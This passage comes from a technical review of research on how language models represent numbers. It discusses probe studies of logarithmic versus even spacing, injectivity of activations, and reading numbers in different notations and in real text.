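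These results are weaker evidence about numbers than the 100% accuracy suggests. At each step, SIPIT already has the preceding tokens and identifies only one new token, using the activation at that token's position. In 482, it identifies the 4 from the activation at the 4 and the 8 from the activation at the 8, so its success does not show that the activation at the 2 contains all three digits. The theorem implies that it does, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave to future work an efficient way to recover a prompt from its last activation alone.

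A researcher who knows the rest of the sentence hardly needs an efficient method to recover a small number. They could run the model on "price" followed by each integer from 0 to 999 and look for the matching activation. The same search over ten-digit numbers would take 9 billion runs.

### Lossy compression in theory and in practice

If the theorem applies to a trained model, replacing 482 with 483 in a sentence always changes the activation, and so does replacing one ten-digit number with another. This would rule out lossy compression in the strict sense, so Zhu and colleagues' suggestion that LLaMA-2's compression may not be lossless would be wrong. The errors of their probes would come from the probes themselves or from differences between activations that are too small for the probes to use.

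However, the theorem applies to exact real numbers, and computers store parameters and activations with a limited number of bits. The parameter settings a computer can store form a finite set, which has no volume, so a guarantee that holds with probability 1 does not strictly cover any stored model.

Some long prompts must share the same stored activation. An activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 coordinates of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits in total. A token from the model's vocabulary of about 128,000 takes 17 bits, so there are more prompts of 3,900 tokens than possible activations. This limit doesn't apply to short prompts, since a ten-digit number takes only about 33 bits.

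How much rounding an activation can tolerate depends on the distance to its neighbours. von Strauss calls the smallest distance between any two prompts in a set the margin, $m$. Errors smaller than $m/2$ cannot make two activations coincide. Rounding each of $d$ coordinates to a multiple of $\delta$ moves an activation by at most $\sqrt{d}\,\delta/2$, so all the prompts remain distinct if

$$\delta < \frac{m}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

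With the distances that Nikolaou and colleagues measured in Llama-3.1-8B, the formula guarantees that rounding is safe with steps below 0.000016 in the first layer and 0.0097 in the last. Coarser rounding will often be harmless too, because the formula assumes the worst case. But the measured distances come from a sample of texts, and some pairs of numbers may be closer than any in that sample.

von Strauss tested rounding on Llama 3 and Qwen models with 100,000 texts from film reviews and web pages. There were no collisions at the models' normal precision or with 8-bit activations. With 4-bit activations there were a few, mostly in deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions with 4-bit or 8-bit weights, but this is a different test. Compressing the weights changes the function that the model computes, whereas rounding the activations directly merges nearby values. The smallest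 distances in the last layer even grew by factors of 1.5 to 5 when they compressed the weights, which could just mean that the activations became larger overall.

### A search can succeed where a linear probe fails

SIPIT can distinguish activations that are only 0.001 apart because it uses the model's weights to compute each candidate's activation. A linear probe must use one set of weights for every number, including numbers it has not seen. A search would also have identified every one of Wallace and colleagues' random number vectors, on which linear probes did barely better than guessing.

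The model's later layers are more like the probe, since they cannot rerun the earlier layers on a thousand candidates. Injectivity therefore implies that different numbers produce different hidden states, within the limits of precision, but it does not establish whether the numbers can be read linearly, whether their representations are evenly spaced, or whether the model uses them.

The theorem also gives a firmer basis to the argument by Pimentel and colleagues that activations contain as much information as the sentence. Under its own assumptions, it proves for the last token what they had to assume, that different sentences give different activations. For a number $x$ drawn at random from 0 to 999 and placed in a fixed sentence, the consequence is easy to state. Mutual information, $I$, measures how many bits one quantity reveals about another, and the activation $h(x)$ satisfies

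$$I(x; h(x)) \leq \log_2 1000 \approx 9.97 \text{ bits}.$$

An activation can carry at most the information contained in the number itself, and it carries all of it if no two numbers share an activation. The same holds after every layer, so the amount of information would stay constant with depth. A probe's accuracy usually rises and falls with depth, and these changes would then reflect how easily the probe can extract the number.

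Even strong probes can miss information that must be there. Pimentel and colleagues estimated how much information BERT's activations contain about a word's part of speech in eleven languages, and did the same for fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector. If an activation identifies its word, it must contain at least as much of this information as the word's fixed vector. They trained 50 neural networks for each estimate and kept the best, yet the estimate for BERT was lower than the one for fastText in six languages, by as much as 0.13 bits in Turkish. They attribute this impossible result to the difficulty of learning from a limited training set.

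### Word identity becomes harder to read with depth

In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) trained probes on activations from 25 models and six languages. At each layer, the probes used the activation at a word to predict its base form, such as "walk" for "walked", and its inflection, such as past tense. In English, a linear probe identified the base form with 80 to 100% accuracy in early layers and became less accurate with depth. In Turkish, accuracy fell from 95% to 25%. Inflection stayed readable throughout, with accuracy above 90% at most depths in every language except Turkish, where it was slightly lower.

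Li and Subramani conclude that models trade word identity for compact representations that help with prediction. Their results are consistent with this kind of lossy compression, but also with the word remaining and becoming harder to read. Probes with a hidden layer were slightly more accurate at most depths, so the linear probes were missing some of the information. Rare words accounted for most of the errors, which suggests that the probes had too few examples of them. The probes also had far more base forms than inflections to choose from, and Li and Subramani acknowledge that this could explain part of the difference between the two tasks.

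Their control task gave each word form a fixed random label, and the probes predicted these labels about as well as the real base forms. The identity of the word was therefore easy to recover from the early layers. In OLMo 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B, accuracy on base forms also tended to fall during training, even though the theorem implies that training does not make the hidden states of different words identical. The theorem does not cover BERT and similar models, in which tokens also attend to later ones, and these had the steepest decline in English. Likewise, a number that probes recover less accurately from deeper layers could still be present there.

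Li and Subramani also observed apparent compression in the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, where a handful of directions account for more than 90% of the variance. This coincides with a few extremely large coordinates. The largest value was about 8,000 in Qwen2.5 1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama 3 8B. Such coordinates dominate the variance without removing information from the others, so a number could still be fully preserved in the remaining few percent of the variance.

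## Even or logarithmic spacing of numbers inside the model

A model can give every number its own activation and still space the numbers unevenly, with 482 and 483 much closer together than 2 and 3. Psychology experiments suggest that young children place numbers on a line in roughly this way, as if on a logarithmic scale. *Number Representations in LLMs* (AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same pattern in GPT-2 Large, Pythia-2.8B, Mistral-7B and three Llama models.

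### Six models, two projections

AlQuabeh and colleagues used the numbers from 1 to 20 and groups of 40 numbers around 100, 1,000 and higher powers of ten. Each prompt repeated three numbers and then gave a fourth for the model to repeat, as in "7=7, 1012=1012, 95=95, 103=". They saved the activation at the last equals sign and kept only the prompts where the model repeated the number correctly.

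They then reduced each activation to a single coordinate in two ways. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the activations vary most, without using the numbers. Partial least squares (PLS) finds the direction along which the activations covary most with the numbers. For each method, they report the layer where one direction explained the most variance in the activations (PCA) or in the numbers (PLS).

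To measure the spacing, they averaged the coordinate within each group and fitted the gaps between successive groups to $\alpha\beta^i$. On an evenly spaced line, the gaps between powers of ten grow tenfold at each step, so $\beta$ is 10. On a logarithmic line, the gaps are equal, so $\beta$ is 1. The table also gives the rank correlation between the coordinate and the numbers, which is 1 if the coordinate puts all the numbers in the right order.

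| Model | PCA: layer | Order | $\beta$ | PLS: layer | Order | $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 18 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 17 | 0.96 | 1.15 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 8 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 1 | 0.78 | 4.65 |
| Llama-2-7B | 3 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 5 | 0.93 | 2.62 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 0.41 | 1.14 | 4 | 0.93 | 2.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4 | 0.93 | 1.33 | 6 | 0.91 | 1.93 |
| Mistral-7B | 3 | 0.96 | 1.05 | 7 | 0.88 | 14.87 |

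AlQuabeh and colleagues conclude that only PCA reveals systematic compression. On their own index, though, PLS also gives compressed spacing in five of the six models, although the compression is weaker than with PCA. For the sixth, Mistral-7B, the index varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 8.28) that it is compatible with even spacing. The PCA result for Llama-3.1-8B is weak evidence about spacing, because the numbers are barely in order along the PCA direction.

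The choice of numbers makes it hard to tell a logarithm from a digit count. Each group straddles a power of ten, so the average number of digits rises by about one from each group to the next. An activation that recorded only a number's length would give a $\beta$ close to 1. As a control, AlQuabeh and colleagues repeated the experiment with random letter strings of matching lengths. In four models, PCA ordered the strings much less accurately than it ordered numbers in most models. In Pythia-2.8B, however, the results for strings and numbers were almost the same, with a rank correlation of 0.89 and a $\beta$ of 0.53 for the strings. PCA also ordered the strings well in Mistral-7B (0.89). The first direction held more of the variance for numbers (31 to 60%) than for letters (16 to 24%), so the models treat numbers differently, but in Pythia-2.8B length alone could produce the compressed spacing.

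### How a fitted projection straightens a curve

PCA and PLS can give different results for the same activations if the activations lie on a curve. Suppose the activations for 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are the two-dimensional points (0, 0.8), (1, −0.5), (2, −1.4) and (3, 1.1). The first coordinate is the base-10 logarithm, while the second falls and then rises. The table shows where each method places the numbers, with positions rescaled to run from 0 to 100.

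| Number | PCA | PLS | Linear probe | Even spacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 33 | 6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 67 | 20 | 10 | 9.9 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

PCA finds logarithmic spacing because it uses the first coordinate, which varies more. PLS weights each coordinate by its covariance with the number, so it includes some of the second coordinate. That coordinate is largest at 1,000, which moves 1,000 away from the other three numbers. An ordinary linear probe uses the weights that minimise its error, and its predictions are 3, 6, 103 and 1,000, which is almost even spacing.

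The spacing along a fitted direction therefore depends on the target the researcher chose to fit. PCA is less biased by this choice, but it discards everything outside one direction, and the choice of test numbers influences which direction has the most variance. Comparing distances between whole activations avoids choosing a direction.

### Distances between whole activations

*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) took this approach. Weber's law, from the psychology of perception, holds that the smallest difference a person can notice between two stimuli is proportional to their size. A logarithmic scale would explain the law because it places equal ratios the same distance apart.

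The main experiments used the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and Cacioli later added Qwen2.5-7B. For the numerical test, Cacioli put each of 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 into five sentences and averaged the five activations at the number's last token. Cacioli then computed the distance between the averaged activations for each of the 325 pairs of numbers, and compared these distances with the differences between the numbers themselves and between their logarithms. Two further tests used 19 durations from one second to one year and 14 lengths from one metre to 1,000 km.

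In layers 16 to 31 of Llama and Mistral, the rank correlation with logarithmic distance ranged from 0.68 to 0.96 across the three kinds of magnitude. Linear distance never gave the best fit. For numbers in Llama, the correlation was 0.93 to 0.96 with logarithmic distance and 0.51 to 0.69 with linear distance. Qwen's correlations were lower, mostly no higher than 0.79, but logarithmic distance again fitted better than linear distance in every layer tested. Cacioli also fitted a power law, $|x^\beta - x'^\beta|$, in which an exponent of 1 means even spacing and an exponent near 0 means logarithmic spacing. The best exponent for numbers was about 0.01.

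Cacioli suggests that the frequency of numbers in text may explain the logarithmic spacing. In 500,000 web documents, the number $n$ occurred roughly in proportion to $n^{-0.77}$, so small numbers were far more common than large ones. A system with limited capacity benefits from spacing common values widely and rare values closely, which for frequencies like these gives approximately logarithmic spacing. Cacioli acknowledges that the evidence is only correlational, because the study did not train a model on text with different frequencies.

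Cacioli separated the logarithm from digit count by estimating how much of the variance in the distances each explained by itself. Log-magnitude accounted for 55 to 63% and digit count for 8 to 15%. This supports a graded representation of size beyond number length, but using numbers that span three orders of magnitude favours the logarithm, which can correlate highly with the distances by separating small numbers from large ones, even if it describes the spacing between neighbouring numbers poorly.

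The follow-up study on categorical perception shows how much the range matters. Cacioli tested numbers from 70 to 130 and compared logarithmic distance alone with logarithmic distance plus a fixed amount for pairs on opposite sides of 100. Adding this step improved the fit in all six models, at every layer in the main analysis. The highest correlation rose from 0.44 to 0.68 in Llama-3-8B and from 0.14 to 0.32 in Mistral-7B. A step at 150, where the number of digits does not change, barely changed the fit. Logarithmic and even spacing are almost the same between 70 and 130, so Mistral's correlation of 0.14 without the step is evidence against both.

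Adding a step at 10 also improved the fit, but by less. In Llama-3-8B, it raised the correlation from 0.92 to 0.94. The tokenizer gives 9 and 10 one token each, so a change in the number of tokens cannot by itself explain the step. These results suggest that the distances between activations are roughly logarithmic over a wide range, with extra gaps where numbers gain a digit.

### Why linear probes can work on logarithmic distances

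AlQuabeh and colleagues found logarithmic spacing, while Zhu and colleagues concluded that models encode numbers linearly. Cacioli presents the Weber's law study as resolving this contradiction. He proposes that linear probes succeed because the compression is smooth and preserves order, so short stretches of it are nearly straight.

Most of the contradiction comes from Cacioli's misreading of Zhu and colleagues. Cacioli says they found that linear target functions predicted probe accuracy better than logarithmic ones, but all of Zhu and colleagues' probes predicted the base-2 logarithm. Those probes would have worked best if the model's number line were perfectly logarithmic.

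Smooth compression alone also would not let a linear probe recover the raw values accurately over a wide range. If the activations for Cacioli's 26 numbers lay along a single line with logarithmic spacing, the best linear probe for the raw values would have an R-squared of about 0.58. A probe that did better would have to use information in some other direction.

The example with four points shows that logarithmic distances are compatible with accurate linear probes, though for a different reason from the one Cacioli gives. If the second coordinate shrinks to a tenth of its size, every distance between the points is within about 3% of the logarithmic distance, because large coordinates contribute most to it. A linear probe still recovers the numbers as well as before by giving the second coordinate ten times the weight. In a real model, noise and the ridge penalty limit how small a useful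 coordinate can be.

Cacioli's own linear probe cannot test either explanation. It had 4,096 weights and only 26 averaged activations to fit, so it reached an R-squared of 1 at every layer.

### Comparisons and the role of early layers

If models compared numbers using logarithmic spacing, their accuracy should depend on the ratio of the numbers. Cacioli asked models which of two quantities was larger, for example "three dozen" or "twenty-eight". Llama-3-8B was right 78.5% of the time and did better at larger ratios, as Weber's law predicts. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same effect, with 83.9% accuracy. Mistral-7B reached 74.8%, but the absolute difference predicted its accuracy better than the ratio did.

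Llama and Mistral performed at chance on durations and lengths (47 to 50%), although their activations for these were also spaced logarithmically. Cacioli takes this as evidence that a model can have this geometry without being able to use it. But the pairs mixed units, so the models may instead have failed to convert between them. In a check, activations for equal quantities in different units were less alike than those for different quantities in the same unit. The study plan called for repeating the test with a single unit if this happened, but Cacioli did not do so.

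The units may also explain the logarithmic pattern. Cacioli took each activation at the last token of the expression, which for "5 minutes" is presumably the unit. Seconds, minutes, hours and days are in order of size, so an activation that mainly represented the unit could produce much of the pattern.

Mistral also scored 50% when comparing ordinary digits, because it always chose the same option. Cacioli concluded that instruction tuning had not enabled it to use magnitude for comparisons. But in the follow-up study, the same version of Mistral answered at least 99.9% of "Which is larger?" questions correctly, so the earlier failure probably came from the prompts.

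Cacioli added vectors along the probe's log-magnitude direction to find out which layers matter for comparison. At layer 5 of Llama, this changed the probability of the answer by 2.8 percentage points on average, about four times the effect of random directions. At layer 23, where the logarithmic pattern was strongest, the effect was only 1.2 times that of random directions. The layers differed less in Mistral, where the effect was 2.9 times that of random directions at layer 13 and 2.3 times at layer 22.

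These results suggest that early layers contribute to the comparison and that the geometry is clearest after that computation is done. They do not show that later layers ignore magnitude. The tested direction came from the probe that could fit any 26 values, and later layers may use magnitude in other directions. If Cacioli changed only the activations at the numbers, the information may also have moved to other token positions by layer 23, as it seemed to in Mistral-7B by layer 20 in Zhu and colleagues' patching experiment.

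### Similarity judgements that mix value and digits

Measuring distances between activations requires access to the model's internals. Marjieh and colleagues instead asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of integers from 0 to 999, so they could include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Apart from a small correction for 0, their logarithmic measure of distance is one minus the ratio of the smaller number to the larger. The distance is 0.5 between 1 and 2 but only 0.002 between 482 and 483.

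In a second version of the prompt, they wrote each number in the form `int(482)`, programming notation for an integer. In a third, they used `str(482)`, which marks the number as a string of characters. The table gives the average R-squared for predicting the ratings from logarithmic distance, from edit distance, and from both together.

| Prompt | Logarithmic distance | Edit distance | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
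| Number alone | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.73 |
| Marked as an integer | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| Marked as a string | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.62 |

When Marjieh and colleagues replaced logarithmic distance with the plain difference between the numbers, the combined R-squared for the first prompt fell to 0.57. Logarithmic spacing thus fits the ratings better than even spacing. The similarity of the digit strings still affects the ratings when the prompt explicitly calls for integers. This effect was stronger in an unfamiliar notation. For Llama-3.1-70B, switching from base 10 to base 4 raised the R-squared for edit distance from 0.11 to 0.37 and lowered the R-squared for logarithmic distance from 0.78 to 0.34.

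A model could have learned from text how people judge similarity, so its ratings may not reflect the spacing of its activations. Marjieh and colleagues therefore also trained linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B, at layer 25 and the last token of the prompt. On pairs of numbers up to 500, the probes' estimates correlated at 0.92 with logarithmic distance and 0.65 with edit distance. The model writes its rating right after that token, so the probes show that its activations contain information about both kinds of distance between the two numbers. They do not directly show how the model spaces individual numbers.

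Similarity between digit strings can also lead models to wrong decisions. In one test, models had to choose which of two test tubes, with compound concentrations of 685 and 791 parts per million, was closer to a target of about 785. Llama-3.1-8B chose the tube with the more similar digits in 37% of such problems, Llama-3.1-70B in 11% and GPT-4o in 0.02%. With five-digit numbers, the rates were 47%, 19% and 0.4%. A model that stores each digit separately could confuse 785 with 685 because they differ in only one digit. If a model does store numbers this way, no single number line, whether evenly or logarithmically spaced, fully describes how it arranges them.

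### How much of an activation the number occupies

*Language Models Do Not Embed Numbers Continuously* (Davies, Nzoyem Ngueguin and colleagues, 2026) examined whether numbers account for most of the variation in the vectors from commercial embedding models or only a tiny part. It compared the share of variance along the first principal component with how well a linear model recovered the numbers, using models from OpenAI, Google and Voyage AI. These models turn a whole text into one vector, mainly for search, so the results may not carry over to activations inside a model that writes text.

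| Numbers | Linear R-squared | Variance in the first component |
|---|---|---|
| Decimals from 0 to 1 | 0.96 to 1.00 | 3 to 29% |
| Decimals from −1 to 1 | 0.93 to 1.00 | 3 to 40% |
| Positive and negative integers | 0.48 to 1.00 | 2 to 44% |

The decimals had 1 to 20 places, and the integers went up to $10^{20}$. The 0.48 came from Google's model, and the other two models stayed above 0.9 throughout. For integers of both signs, the first component mostly separated positive from negative numbers, and other components captured their size.

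A continuous embedding of numbers has all its variance in one component only if the numbers lie on a straight line. Davies and colleagues argue that any continuous embedding should have this property, because a number is a single quantity. But a circle is also continuous, and its first component holds only half the variance. With ten circles of equal size, a simple version of the sinusoidal codes that Kadlčík and colleagues studied, the first component would hold 5%. The low shares therefore show that the numbers do not lie on a straight line, but not that the embedding is discontinuous.

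The high R-squared values are also weak evidence of precision, since a probe can reach 0.99 on numbers between 0 and 1 by recovering only the first decimal place. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) reports that text embedding models, including those built on large language models, struggle to preserve numerical details.

The variance outside the first component may reflect properties of a number other than its size. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (2026) found linear directions both for magnitude and for whether a number is odd or even. The subspaces differed between tasks, but linear maps could largely convert one into another.

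PCA cannot say which of these properties accounts for how much of the variance. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, propose an encoding probe for this purpose. It reverses the usual direction and uses ridge regression to predict the activation from a set of features. The researcher then removes one feature, refits the probe, and measures how much worse the prediction becomes:

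$$\text{contribution of } f = R^2_{\text{all features}} - R^2_{\text{all except } f}.$$

The encoding probe measures only what each correlated feature adds beyond the others. Shen and colleagues tested it on BERT and on wav2vec2, a speech model, but not on numbers. Ordinary probes of the standard wav2vec2 identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. Yet removing phonetic features worsened the encoding probe's fit more than removing the speaker's identity did. In a version tuned to recognise speakers, ordinary probes could still identify speech sounds from the top layers, although phonetic features explained almost none of the variance there.

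For numbers, the features could include the logarithm, the digit count, each digit and waves of several periods. This would directly test whether log-magnitude explains anything that the digits and their count do not. Shen and colleagues warn that a larger or richer set of features tends to receive more credit, so comparing one logarithm with thirty digit features would need care.

Even if the contribution were small, the model could still hold the information, and it could still be important for reading the number. In the four-point example with the second coordinate shrunk to a tenth of its size, that coordinate holds only 0.8% of the variance, but without it the R-squared of a linear probe for the value falls from almost 1 to 0.68.

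## The same quantity in other notations and in real text

The experiments on spacing mostly used numbers in ordinary digits and short, fixed sentences. But people also write 570 as 5.7 × 10², and most numbers a model reads appear in longer texts. If a model represents the quantity and not just the characters, one probe should be able to read it in both notations and in any context. Yuchi, Du and Eisner tested this in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, published in March 2026 at EACL, a computational linguistics conference.

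### One probe for two notations

Yuchi and colleagues studied seven open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They prompted the models to choose the larger of two numbers, for example 5.7 × 10² or 580. They generated 1,400 pairs for each length from two to nine digits and converted one number in each pair to scientific notation. They used 8,000 pairs for training, 1,600 for choosing the best layer and 1,600 for testing. At every layer, they fitted a ridge probe with $\lambda = 1$ to predict a number's base-2 logarithm from the activation at the number's last token.

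To test real text, they ran whole scientific papers through the models and probed numbers written with a decimal point or in scientific notation, using 4,000 to train the probes and 500 to test them. The table shows the results for layer 31 of Mistral-7B, which has 32 layers. For comparison, the last row gives the approximate scores of a probe that used only the order of magnitude of the synthetic numbers.

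| Test numbers | R-squared | Median relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic questions, both notations | above 0.998 | 2.3% |
| Scientific papers | 0.51 | 19% |
| Synthetic questions, order of magnitude only | 0.988 | 58% |

The probe in the first row was trained on both notations. Probes trained on only one did badly on the other. R-squared was 0.56 when a probe trained on ordinary numbers was tested on scientific notation, and 0.34 in the reverse case. Yuchi and colleagues explain that many probe directions fit the examples in one notation equally well, but only some also work for the other.

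The position of the probe may contribute to this. The last token of 5.7 × 10² is the exponent, 2, so its embedding alone reveals the order of magnitude. In Mistral, the last token of 37,002 is also 2, but it is the units digit. A probe that has learned to map a final 2 to hundreds will give the wrong magnitude for 37,002.

The mixed probe could have succeeded even if the model represents the two notations differently. For example, one direction might encode the size of ordinary numbers and stay constant for scientific notation, while a second direction does the reverse. A linear probe trained on both notations could add the two directions and read either notation, but a probe trained on only one would fail on the other, as happened here.

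### From R-squared to percentages

The synthetic numbers range from 10 to almost a billion, and their base-2 logarithms have a standard deviation of about 7.7. An R-squared of 0.998 therefore means a typical error of about 0.34 in the logarithm, or a factor of 1.27 in the number itself. The estimate for 570 would typically fall between about 450 and 720.

The reported error of 2.3% is much smaller because it is a median. Yuchi and colleagues take the median absolute error of the logarithms and convert it to a percentage:

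$$\text{relative error} = 2^{\,\mathrm{median}\,|\hat{y} - \log_2 x|} - 1.$$

Half the estimates are within 2.3% of the true value, which for 570 means between 557 and 583. If the errors followed a bell curve, a median error of 2.3% would correspond to an R-squared of about 0.99996. If the actual R-squared was lower, most estimates were close and a few were far off.

The results for scientific papers show the same pattern more strongly. With bell-shaped errors, a median error of 19% and an R-squared of 0.51 could occur together only if the numbers in the papers typically differed from their average by a factor of about 1.45. Decimals in scientific papers surely vary much more than that, so a minority of very poor estimates must be responsible for the low R-squared.

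Even a 2.3% error is too large for the question in the prompt, since 570 and 580 differ by only 1.8%. When Yuchi and colleagues used the probe's two estimates to decide which number was larger, accuracy began to fall once the numbers were within a factor of 2 of each other and reached chance when they were within about 15%.

### Why the scores fall on scientific papers

A difference in the range of numbers can change R-squared but cannot explain why the median error was eight times as large. Yuchi and colleagues suggest that numbers in papers have many roles, which the model may represent in different subspaces, so a single linear probe cannot read them all. They also say that the 2.3% figure was possible only because the probes had overfitted to very specific prompts.

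The first explanation is plausible because of how they collected the numbers. Their search pattern excludes strings such as 3.2.1 but matches the 3.2 in "Section 3.2", where representing a size would be of little use to the model. Marjieh and colleagues similarly note that 911 can be a quantity or a string of digits, depending on the context. The papers can also contain numbers below 1 and negative exponents, whereas every synthetic number was at least 10.

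A simpler explanation is that the probe for papers had too little training data. Mistral's activations have 4,096 coordinates, so this probe had slightly more weights than numbers to train on. Overfitting is close to its worst at that ratio, and how much the ridge penalty helps depends on the scale of the activations. The synthetic problems provided up to 16,000 training numbers. Yuchi and colleagues had selected 100,000 papers to search, so they could probably have trained the probe on many more numbers and checked whether the error fell.

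Under any of these explanations, the model could still have kept the number. Kadlčík and colleagues attribute earlier findings that number representations seemed imprecise to inadequate probes, and Štefánik and colleagues recovered most unseen integers from natural text with a sinusoidal probe. But those integers were single tokens inserted at random, so the result does not establish how well models keep a decimal such as 0.0473 in its original sentence.

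### Choosing the larger number

Yuchi and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to predict, from the activation at the end of the prompt, which number was larger. For comparison, they showed the models one solved example and asked them the same question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the 1,600 test problems. The last two columns are for the models' answers after fine-tuning (further training on the task).

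| Model | Model's answer | Linear classifier | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with probe loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0 | 98.9 | 96.2 | 99.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.2 | 97.4 | 84.1 | 95.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8 | 95.6 | 86.7 | 89.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.1 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 95.8 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 53.4 | 93.5 | 87.8 | 90.3 |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.8 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 94.6 |
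| Mistral-7B | 50.0 | 96.4 | 95.7 | 99.3 |

When the two numbers were in different notations, the classifier was right at least 93% of the time, while the accuracy of the models' own answers ranged from chance to 70%. The models compared numbers in the same notation with 100% accuracy. GPT-4.1, a much larger model from OpenAI, answered 94% of the mixed-notation problems correctly.

The comparison favours the classifier, which learned from 8,000 labelled problems while the models saw only one. Some wrong answers had little to do with the numbers. Llama-2-7B always chose the position, first or second, that had held the correct answer in the example. Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B lost their bias towards one position when given up to five examples in which the correct position alternated. But the small models remained near chance when the two numbers were within about 7% of each other,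 so the prompt was not the only problem.

It is also unclear how much of the comparison the models had already done. If the activation at the end of the prompt contains the logarithms of both numbers, a linear classifier can make the comparison itself by subtracting one from the other and checking the sign. In four of the seven models, though, the classifier was much more accurate on close pairs than comparing the probe's two estimates was. Yuchi and colleagues infer that those models had compared the numbers internally.

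### Early layers and fine-tuning

Probes could estimate a number's size accurately only after several layers, and could compare numbers accurately only later. For scientific notation, the best probes were near the top of the model. Yuchi and colleagues suspect that information appearing this late cannot help the model answer, so they averaged the scores of the probes on the first three layers. This average correlated strongly with how often each model answered correctly, even though the early probes performed poorly.

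This is weak evidence because it comes from only seven models. Five of them answered between 50 and 58% of the problems correctly, so the correlation depends heavily on the other two, Qwen3-8B and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. Qwen models may differ from the rest in many ways, including their training data. The classifier accuracies in the table correlate with the models' answers at only about 0.45, which could easily be chance with seven models.

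To test for a causal link, Yuchi and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the comparison problems in two ways. Ordinary fine-tuning rewarded only the correct text. The other version also trained a linear classifier at 90% of the model's depth, and added its loss to the training objective:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + 0.02\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{classifier}}.$$

The additional loss changes the weights of the classifier and every layer below it, so it pushes the model to make the comparison easier to read. Average accuracy rose from 57.3% to 91.6% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 94.8% with the additional loss. The 3.2-point gain is over ordinary fine-tuning, although the study's abstract describes it as a gain over the base models.

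The gain was uneven across models. The DeepSeek model built on Qwen improved by 11.1 points, and without it the average gain would have been 1.9 points. Llama-2-7B improved by 0.1 points and Llama-3.1-8B worsened by 0.6 points, differences of only 2 and 10 problems out of 1,600. Training with a loss for the probe that predicts magnitudes did not help, perhaps because those predictions were already very accurate on the synthetic problems.

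If the gain is reliable, adding the classifier's loss improves the answers, but not necessarily because the models use the direction the classifier relies on. The loss gives the model a second training signal about which number is larger, which could help by changing other parts of the computation. Yuchi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not change the representations while the model was answering, which would have tested more directly whether it uses them.

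### Irrelevant numbers in the same prompt

Real prompts often contain several numbers, and the others may affect what a probe reads. Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models*, using facts that the model has to recall, such as the area of a city or the year of a person's birth. For example, one prompt gave the areas of Anaheim (131) and Gdynia (135) before a question about the area of Sapporo. The study used Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) and Qwen2.5 (3B and 32B), with 1,000 questions for each of six attributes.

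Takagi and colleagues fitted their probes with partial least squares and applied them to the activation at the final question mark. They then measured whether the probe's estimate $I$ followed the average of the example answers, $E$. Since both could be related to the true answer $A$, they used a partial rank correlation, which removes its influence:

$$r(I, E \mid A) = \frac{r(I,E) - r(I,A)\,r(E,A)}{\sqrt{\left(1 - r(I,A)^2\right)\left(1 - r(E,A)^2\right)}}.$$

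When the prompt included eight examples, all four models' estimates shifted towards them. In the Llama models, the correlation rose in early layers, peaked in the middle and then declined. In the Qwen models, it first fell, then rose slowly and peaked again in late layers.

The models' answers also followed the examples, more strongly with more examples and in smaller models. In the larger models, the probe's estimate correlated less with the answer than with the examples, and this gap grew with model size. Takagi and colleagues conclude that larger models can recall facts despite the disturbance, using mechanisms that a linear probe does not capture. Their results are correlations, which measure how consistently the estimates followed the examples but not how far the estimates moved.

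### A corrupted copy or a disturbed probe

When surrounding text changes an activation by a vector $\delta$, the estimate of a linear probe with weights $w$ changes by $w \cdot \delta$, whether $\delta$ damages the model's record of the number or only adds something else along $w$. For example, a model that stored 482 exactly on several circles could keep all of them intact while the probe's estimate moved to 520.

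A probe can also respond to a different quantity from the one the researcher intended. In Takagi and colleagues' experiments, a probe trained on the year people started work predicted their birth year better than the probe trained on birth years did. The two years have a correlation of 0.98 in the underlying data, so the training examples do little to distinguish them.

In this study, the prompt did not contain the answer, so the model had no copy of it to corrupt. The examples may have changed the model's own estimate, in which case the probe read the shift correctly. If a model has not learned the area of Sapporo, a value close to the areas of the other cities is a reasonable estimate. Smaller models have learned fewer facts and would have to estimate more often, which could explain why the examples influenced them more. The partial correlation controls for the true answer but not for whether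 the model has learned it.

When probes fail on numbers that appear in the prompt, the evidence so far suggests that the change in format disrupts the probe and that the model still represents the number. Yuchi and colleagues' probes failed when the notation changed, but a probe trained on both notations could read both. Similarly, Štefánik and colleagues' arithmetic probes did poorly on natural text, but the researchers could still recover numbers from it.

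The same approach would work for irrelevant numbers. In "price 482, quantity 37", the quantity comes too late to affect the activation at 482, but the price can affect the activation at 37. A researcher could train one probe for the quantity on examples with a constant price and another on examples with random prices, then test both on new prices. If only the first probe's estimates changed with the price, the quantity would still be intact. If the second probe also lost accuracy, despite having enough training data, the price might have damaged the copy of the quantity at 37, or changed its form into one that no single linear probe could decode.

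## Sequences, tables and games: copied inputs or computed quantities

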